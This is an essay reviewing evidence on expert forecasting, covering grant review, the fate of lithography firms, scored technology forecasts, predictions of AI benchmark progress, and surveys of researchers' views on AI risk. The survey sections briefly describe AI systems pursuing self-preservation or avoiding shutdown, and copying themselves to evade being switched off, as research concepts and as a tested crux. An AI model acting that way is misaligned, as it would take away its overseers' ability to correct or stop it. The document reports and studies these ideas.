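In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) used a real grant competition at an American medical school to test how reviewers judge other people's new ideas. They recruited 142 researchers from inside and outside the disease area as reviewers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. Nobody knew who had written what. Boudreau and colleagues compared subject keywords to measure how close each proposal was to each reviewer's own work, and looked for keywords that had not appeared together before to measure how novel it was.

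Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant reviewers did. Reviewers also gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, although a little novelty raised the score.

Boudreau and colleagues did not find that reviewers closest to a proposal's field penalized novelty more than other reviewers did, as we would expect if expertise made people blind to new ideas. I would not lean on this too heavily, because the estimate is imprecise (−0.38, standard error 1.06) and the true effect could be fairly large in either direction. Still, reviewers in general seem to have disliked very novel proposals, whatever their expertise.

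The lower scores also don't show that the experts were wrong, because nobody knew how good the proposals were. The closest experts may have been harsher because they could see more of the faults. The researchers say they cannot rule out that the most novel proposals were worse on average.

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, got closer to measuring accuracy by using a proxy for the quality of projects submitted to the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and the information helped slightly more than the bias hurt. An earlier draft, Li (2013), *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, reports that the bias favoured work in the reviewer's own area. This is the opposite of what happened at the medical school. One possible reason is that the medical school hid the applicants' names, while NIH reviewers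 knew whose work they were reading.

On Li's figures, replacing biased experts with neutral outsiders would lead to slightly worse choices of projects. However, the result is about experts judging current work in their own specialty, and an expert in an older technology has the same bias without all of the information about its successor.

Reviewers may also be more open to new ideas once somebody has made them work. Journal reviewers can see the results, which grant reviewers have to imagine. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, found that reviewers did not substantially disfavour novel papers and that editors, especially at *Cell*, preferred them.

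### Firms that lost their markets

The best industrial evidence for the claim comes from aligners, machines that position a patterned mask over a silicon wafer and shine light through it to print a circuit. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied how established aligner makers lost their lead to newcomers when a new design kept most of the old components but changed how they worked together. Such a change makes part of a firm's knowledge obsolete, and the firm has trouble noticing because the parts look familiar.

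Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. In a contact aligner the mask touches the wafer during exposure, while its successor, the proximity aligner, protects the mask by leaving a narrow gap between them. Kasper's engineers already knew how to set a gap, because their old machines held the mask and wafer apart while the operator lined them up. But in the new machine the gap had to stay accurate during exposure, which was much harder. When customers complained of poor results, Kasper blamed the customers' own processing. Canon then brought out a better proximity aligner, and Kasper's engineers examined it and called it a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

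These engineers had the machine in front of them when they judged it, and they missed exactly what had changed. They carried over an old assumption as clearly as the British experts did when they assumed a heavy rocket casing. But this example comes from a single industry, which Henderson and Clark chose because it had gone through several such changes.

A firm's failure is usually weak evidence that its engineers misjudged the new technology. Suppose an established firm earns $10 on each old product it sells, and either it or a newcomer would earn $4 on each new one. When a customer switches to the new product, a newcomer that makes the sale gains $4, while the established firm loses $6 even if it makes the sale itself. The two firms could read the same accurate engineering report and make opposite decisions. The established firm may still be wrong to delay, since its customers may leave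 anyway, but that would be a commercial mistake rather than a technical one.

Rebecca Henderson later tried to separate the two explanations in an article summarized in AcaWiki's *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*. Established firms may underinvest in a radical innovation because it threatens their existing profits, or they may pursue it badly. Henderson found support for both explanations in the aligner industry. Established firms concentrated on incremental improvements, and when they attempted something radical, they got less from their research than newcomers did.

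Polaroid's engineers seem to have understood the new technology well. *Capabilities, Cognition, and Inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) describes how the company was spending 42% of its research budget on digital imaging by 1989 and had a prototype of a high-resolution digital camera in 1992. It did not sell one until 1996, by which time dozens of other firms were in the market. Senior managers had grown up with a business that sold cameras cheaply and made its profit on film, and they did not believe that a camera without film could make money. They carried over this assumption about the business, but the engineers would have given a good answer if asked in 1992 whether digital cameras would work.

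The most popular general theory of such failures is Clayton Christensen's idea of disruptive innovation, in which good firms keep improving their products for their best customers until a cheaper and initially worse product overtakes them. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh (2015), in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, reviewed 77 examples from Christensen's books with experts on each industry. They asked whether the established firm had been improving its product, whether the product had exceeded what customers needed, whether the firm could have responded but did not, and whether the new product then caused the firm to fail. Only seven of the 77 cases had all four features, even though Christensen had chosen the cases himself and they should, if anything, have favored his theory. It is therefore worth checking whether a case happened as the theory describes before citing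 it as proof that experts cannot see what is coming.

Specialists can also give up on an old technology too soon. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, examined the "unexpectedly long old age" of optical lithography, the method of printing chips with light. People in the industry repeatedly expected it to reach its physical limits and give way to X-rays or electron beams, but engineers kept extending those limits by improving the lenses, light sources and chemicals. This error concerns the predecessor and is the opposite of the one the claim describes. A study that looked only at technologies that were replaced could easily miss it.

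### Forecasts that researchers have scored

Counting forecasts avoids having to infer beliefs from business decisions. In *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013) scored a large collection of published forecasts on many subjects. Short-range forecasts were clearly more accurate than long-range ones, as were forecasts that used quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, rather than qualitative ones. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so they did not fit the common view that experts always underestimate technology.

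Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts based on expert opinion were the most likely to come true eventually, though quantitative methods predicted dates better. Experts were therefore relatively good at judging whether something would happen, which is weak evidence against my earlier guess that old expertise misleads people most about feasibility. The evidence is weak because the study did not sort the experts by which technology they knew.

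In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about weapons and other physical effects. Readers familiar with famous failures would probably have expected worse from forecasts made 25 years ahead.

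Both collections largely lack the evidence the claim needs, which is specialists' dismissals of new devices. People who publish forecasts mostly write about what they think will happen. A specialist who thinks a new device is nonsense usually says so in a meeting, as Leahy did, so researchers never score the prediction.

Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) compared experts with simple statistical models in *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*. For six energy technologies, including solar panels, they took cost forecasts that specialists had given in earlier years and checked them against actual costs in 2019. The models knew nothing about engineering. One kind assumed that costs would go on falling at the same rate each year. The other used Wright's law, which says that cost falls by a fixed percentage every time total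 production doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then after ten doublings it is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about a ninth of where it started. An expert who knows every obstacle to the next improvement may find a ninefold fall hard to believe, even if the technology has already done it once.

The models' middle estimates were closer to the real costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges included the actual figure more often. The experts' ranges were too narrow, which is consistent with the overconfidence predicted by the weak version of the claim. But these experts specialized in the new technologies, such as solar power, and still underestimated their progress. The models also underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies.

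Caution about a new technology is weak evidence that a person is thinking in terms of the old one. For years the International Energy Agency, which governments founded after the oil crisis of 1973, published scenarios in which the growth of solar power levelled off. Critics blamed a fossil-fuel mentality, and perhaps they were partly right, but solar specialists were too cautious as well. Forecasters can also be too optimistic, as when the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be far cheaper than it turned out to be.

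To measure what expertise in the older technology adds, researchers would have to ask gas-turbine engineers, solar engineers and well-informed people from neither industry the same questions about what will happen by specific dates, then compare their answers with the outcomes. I know of no study that has done this for energy.

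## Forecasts of AI progress that can now be checked

Researchers have asked specialists and able outsiders the same dated questions about AI, and some of the dates have passed. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the source of the hydrogen forecasts, asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known.

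One question asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The domain experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. On the Brier scale, where 0 is perfect, the experts score

(0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

and the superforecasters 0.95, both far worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by answering 50%.

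Three other questions were about scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
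| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. If we multiply the four likelihood ratios, the results were about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That exaggerates the experts' lead, because multiplying the ratios treats the questions as independent, and anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four.

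Luck may also explain why the experts were less wrong about AI. They expected more progress than the superforecasters in climate technology too, and there their optimism made them more wrong. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also more optimistic about hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

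A typical member of the educated public would have ranked near the third percentile of the participants. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not beat a rule that extended the current trend.

In an earlier contest, by contrast, general

 forecasters came closer than a specialist, though both greatly underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks, including MATH. The best model at the time solved about 7% of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and just over 50% by 2025. The 2025 forecast surprised Steinhardt, who had thought the problems would stay hard for longer, but a Google model reached 50% in June 2022.

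### Mathematicians and FrontierMath

Mathematicians can judge better than almost anyone how hard a problem is for a person, but this skill may not help them predict how soon a machine will solve it.

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished problems that typically take a specialist hours and sometimes days. The Fields Medalist Terence Tao reviewed some of them. According to Creative Collaboration's *New secret math benchmark stumps AI models and PhDs alike* (2024), Tao thought that in the near term only a real specialist or "a semi-expert like a graduate student in a related field", perhaps helped by AI and algebra software, could solve them. Tao also expected the problems to remain hard for AI for at least several years.

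AI systems took less than two years to solve most of the original FrontierMath problems. Progress was slow at first, and the Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026* resolved as no. Epoch had by then added an even harder set called Tier 4. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, and that by the middle of the year Fable 5 scored 88% on it and 87% on the original problems. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98% on Tier 4.

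Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. That is a reason to be careful with OpenAI's scores, but it does not explain why Anthropic's model scored almost as well.

People who bet on the benchmark also underestimated the pace of progress, even with a few months to go. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* put the chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of the year at 4%. Some of their error may have come from faults in the test rather than from misjudging AI. In June, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 other faulty ones. If the faults were mostly wrong answers in the key, even a perfect solver could not have reached 90% before the correction.

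Around the time of the launch, Epoch AI also asked mathematicians when AI would do research by itself. Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, guessed that it would overtake humans in "about ten years or so". Tao did not expect it to work unassisted within three or four years, and thought mathematicians would first need long experience working alongside it.

Tao's three or four years are not over, and AI has already settled several famous conjectures. But solving chosen problems is different from doing research in general. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 problems that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem for each system. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, solved two of them (3%). Tao was clearly too pessimistic about the original FrontierMath benchmark, but he may have been only slightly too pessimistic about research.

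In July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof's olympiad result, the mathematician Timothy Gowers called it "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". He had underestimated what AI could already do. Some apparently poor forecasts by task experts may likewise reflect out-of-date information about current AI, which is much easier to correct than a bad theory of how AI will develop.

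Borcherds had a low opinion of mathematicians who say there are things AI will never do because it lacks understanding. Strong chess players had told him the same about chess programs twenty or thirty years earlier, and the limit they predicted never appeared. Mathematics may not resemble chess. Still, the analogy led Borcherds to a bolder forecast than that of Tao, who has similar standing in mathematics.

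Short tests in 2026 also suggested that progress was fast. In February a group of mathematicians set AI ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. Howlett (2026) opened *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* by writing that AI "is not about to replace mathematicians". Four months later, the best model got six or seven of a second set of ten problems basically right (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*).

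Forecasters with broader backgrounds also underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. In August and September 2025, it asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts put the probability at 60% by 2040, and Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports 20% by 2030. Little more than a year later, mathematicians had a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts were computer scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, so this mistake can't be attributed to mathematicians.

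### Aaronson and Fortnow on P versus NP

Another Millennium Prize problem, P versus NP, is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. For example, a completed sudoku is quick to check, but a large one may take very long to fill in. Most complexity theorists believe the answer is no (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

On 25 November 2026, after a run of AI results in complexity theory, the theorist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that for the first time he felt that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". In December Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, held to an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine." Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but sees no good approach to proving it.

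Differences in expertise cannot explain this disagreement, since both men have worked on computational complexity for decades and both had just watched AI refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They seem to differ on how far past difficulties will apply to AI. Theorists have proved that several broad families of technique cannot settle P versus NP, and those limits apply to machines as much as to people. Anyone who expects machines to find other techniques as slowly as people have may be carrying over an assumption from human research, though it is also possible that no technique within reach of either will work.

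These two forecasts will be hard to score. Fortnow's fails if a proof appears in his lifetime, but the other, "not far", has no date. The disagreement would be much more useful to others if both forecasters gave a probability of a proof by the end of 2030.

### Virologists, on paper and at the bench

Experts in biology have made two sets of forecasts about AI that have resolved, and they erred in opposite directions.

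Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. One question was when AI would match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants expected this after 2030. Testing with the organization SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

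The error affected their estimates of danger. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI passed this test. AI had already passed it, so the estimate that applied was the second, five times the first. The experts also thought that safeguards on models, together with screening of DNA orders, could reverse most of the increase in risk.

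The other forecasts concerned a laboratory trial in which the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some to use the internet alone and the rest to use language models as well. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people how many novices in each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

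| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The small difference between the two actual results could easily be due to chance, so the models available in mid-2025 gave no measurable help. Everyone had expected too much help from them, especially the virologists. The sample included only 17 virologists, so the difference between their forecasts and the others' is uncertain.

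In the first column, the median virologist expected nearly a third of untrained people to succeed without any AI, more than four times the actual share. The difference between the first and second columns is similar for virologists (ten points) and superforecasters (eight), so the virologists' extra error seems to have come from overestimating what novices could do unaided. People who have cultured cells for years may forget how much the work depends on manual skill, which a written test doesn't measure.

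The test and laboratory results are compatible, because a model can explain why a cell culture died and still be unable to stop a beginner from contaminating it. After learning the trial's result, most of the forecasters cut their estimates, and the median prediction for a repeat with 2026 models was 7%.

Superforecasters are the task experts on the question of how soon AI will forecast as well as they do. In 2025 Nate Silver, a statistician who forecasts for a living, said it would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. By July 2026 the institute had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The margins of error are wide, and professional forecasters were still ahead of the bots in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring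 Results*, but Cowen's answer looks much closer than Silver's.

### Forecasts that came out too fast

Self-driving cars provide the clearest examples of excessive optimism. In a 2015 talk, Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving car project, said his team was committed to making sure that his eleven-year-old son would not need a driving licence when he became old enough for one in four and a half years. In April 2019, Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis to be on the road the following year. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but teenagers still learn to drive. Both men had inside knowledge of the technology and a product to promote.

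The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who later replied to Sutton's essay on the bitter lesson, published dated predictions in January 2018 to counter this kind of enthusiasm. He was right that general self-driving was much further off than the companies said. But he seems to have gone too far in predicting that no driverless taxi service would let riders choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks has pointed out that people at a control centre still advise the cars when they get stuck, so whether the prediction failed depends partly on what counts as driverless.

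Hinton's forecast about radiologists was a similar mistake about jobs. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) tested forecasts about productivity in a small experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They had 16 programmers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, machine learning experts predicted 38%, and the programmers themselves predicted 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

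Those tools were far weaker than today's, and only 16 people took part, so the experiment is weak evidence of what AI does for programmers now. It is more useful as a test of forecasters. The task experts came closest, though they also got the direction of the effect wrong, and the machine learning experts did no better than the economists.

The ranking of the groups changes from one question to the next. AI experts beat generalists on the tournament's benchmarks, but Steinhardt's generalists were closer than Steinhardt himself. Virologists did worst on the laboratory trial, while programmers did least badly on the programming trial. These results give little evidence that adjacent experts are reliably worse than successor experts or able outsiders. None of the studies compared people trained in symbolic AI with people trained in machine learning, so they bear only indirectly on the claim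 about older technologies.

The errors depended more on the kind of question than on the kind of forecaster. Most forecasts of test scores underestimated the pace of progress, while most of the forecasts here about what AI would do for people at work or on the road overestimated it. A better model is enough to raise test scores, but a driverless taxi service or a novice's success in a laboratory also depends on other factors, such as a regulator's permission or manual skill.

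Forecasting questions about benchmarks are also an unusual sample of questions about AI progress. Researchers tend to build a benchmark around a task that models are beginning to do but mostly fail, and a computer can usually mark the answers. Developers then work to raise the score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A forecaster who had learned from the tournament to always expect faster progress would have done well on FrontierMath and badly on Active Site's trial.

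### Forecasts still waiting for an answer

In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, one forecast nearly came true before the survey closed. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, counted in the hours an expert would need. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

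The same survey covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2050. The superforecasters' corresponding date was 2047. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

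The question is about when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which is not quite the same as when it will exist. According to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its reporting of another LEAP question after critics found an error caused by this kind of wording.

Superforecasters have raised their estimates of AI's effect on society more than experts have. LEAP asked the same people twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's effect by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap between them. The public's average hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters had been further off on benchmarks, which may explain why they revised more, but nobody will know until 2040 whether they revised by the right amount.

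Machine learning researchers have changed their forecasts even more abruptly. Sarma and colleagues report that in one large survey, the researchers' median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey conducted a year before. A change that large in one year is a reason not to place much confidence in either forecast.

The boldest current forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates than before, but its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) moved them much earlier. All the forecasters in the later update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Before the revision, the earliest of their forecasts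 gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

These authors specialize in forecasting AI and follow it more closely than most of LEAP's panel, which includes many economists and policy researchers. That should help them with facts about the present, which Gowers and the biologists had not kept up with. It helps less with predicting how faster research would lead to AI that outperforms experts everywhere, because nobody has a record of successful forecasts about such a step. Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 also comes from different definitions. The 2027 date is for AI that can do one office job, while LEAP's panel was forecasting AI that is good at every office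 job and is sold within a price limit.

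## What surveys show about expert background and views of AI risk

Researchers cannot score forecasts of human extinction the way they scored the 2022 tournament's forecasts of benchmarks. No one would be left to score them if AI killed everyone, and a safe century would be consistent with both a 5% forecast and a 0.1% forecast. Surveys therefore cannot settle who is right about the danger from AI, but they can help test whether older expertise misleads people about it. If training in some field distorts people's judgment of AI, people from that field should answer differently from everyone else.

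### AI researchers

The largest survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which produced the median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. In October 2023 the researchers invited people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them replied, a response rate of 15%. The researchers described the subject only vaguely in the invitation and offered $50, so that the survey would not attract mainly people with strong views on risk.

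Each respondent saw at most one of three questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

| Probability that... | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second answer should not be higher than the first. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the researchers assigned the questions at random, and the groups are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Mentioning loss of control probably made extinction easier to imagine.

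Wording had larger effects elsewhere in the survey. The forecast date for AI outperforming people was 2047 when the question referred to every task and 2116 when it referred to every occupation, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. A gap of five percentage points between two groups of experts therefore means little unless both groups answered the same question.

Survey results also depend on how catastrophe is defined. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The panel's definition included a financial loss of $100 billion, so these estimates are not directly comparable to a median of 5% for extinction.

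Background made little difference in the 2023 survey. The median probability of extinction was 5% in both industry and academia. It was 10% among people who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in Europe or North America. People who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues also report that 71% of the first group and 34% of the second gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. The 71% figure cannot be right if both groups' median answer to the same question was 5%, as another of their tables reports.

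These answers are now three years old. In July 2025 Katja Grace wrote, in reply to the forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". The AI Impacts blog, where her group announces its work, had no post announcing them by the end of October 2025.

### Field's "tool" and "agent" views

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements about AI risk and said how well they knew four concepts from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Another was scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI that is more capable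 than its supervisors.

Field found two clusters of statements about AI. In the "controllable tool" view, future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can always switch them off, and the risk of catastrophe is overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AIs will develop drives to preserve themselves, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Many people do not fit neatly into either cluster. Since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

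| Average agreement (1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The safety researchers' answers look very different from the others', but there were only about ten safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship where Field did the study. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them answered these questions.

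The last row suggests that part of the dispute is about capabilities. A person who thinks current methods will never produce AGI has less reason to worry about it, whatever they think of the arguments about control.

Most respondents did not know the safety literature; 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and 58% of scalable oversight. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the link between knowledge and concern was weak overall. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

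People may believe that AI can always be switched off because ordinary software usually can be. Field's data cannot show whether this is the reason, because he did not compare people trained in different kinds of AI or software.

### Eight weeks of debate

If people are sceptical of AI risk because they do not know the arguments, learning them should change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a test of this from April and May 2023. A later version of the paper appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

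The researchers brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of the worried participants. For eight weeks the two sides read background material, argued online and held video calls in which each person had to summarize the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31.

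At the start, the median sceptic gave AI a 0.10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. The median worried participant gave it 25%. By the end, the sceptics' median was 0.12% and the worried participants' was 20%. The debate caused little of this small convergence. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4.

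Ignorance of the other side's case does not seem to explain the gap, since each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median worried participant gave 88%. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, the median estimates were 30% among sceptics and 40% among worried participants.

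The remaining disagreements were about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median date for AI displacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. The groups answered differently because the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

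The researchers also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Knowing the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant.

There is a mathematical reason not to expect much more. Today's estimate has to equal the average of a person's possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% has a probability p of moving up to 1% by 2030. Then

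p × 1% ≤ 0.1%

so p can be at most 10%. A consistent sceptic must therefore expect to remain a sceptic, however open-minded they are.

The study gives weak evidence about experts in general, because the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly. The sceptics had also already heard opposing arguments in the earlier tournament and kept their estimates below 1%.

### Comparing professions

The clearest differences between groups come from a poll reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups how likely an existential catastrophe would be if AI learned to do most human jobs. The average answer was 24% among people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, 18% among people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 8% among the most-cited AI authors, and 6% among members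 of the Greek association for AI.

The people at the general-intelligence conferences differed from the other respondents in that they had chosen to attend a meeting about the kind of AI in question. Müller and Bostrom describe the difference as one between theoretical and technical groups, but they also report that the vast majority of people at those conferences did technical work.

Differences between expert groups are smaller in newer surveys. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported no systematic differences between the computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals on its LEAP panel. Individuals differed much more. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. One could therefore predict little about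 a panel member's views from their profession.

Economists and AI experts differ about how much AI would raise growth. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI could outperform all software engineers and act as a highly competent chief executive. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. If it happened, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.3% for 2030 and 3.5% for 2050, while the median AI expert expected 3.7% and 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Over twenty years, an economy growing at 3.5% a year would double, while one growing at 5.3% would become 2.8 times as large.

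*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people about computers that could have subjective experience. Participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The median participant gave a 20% chance that such minds would exist by 2030 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find the idea plausible or important.

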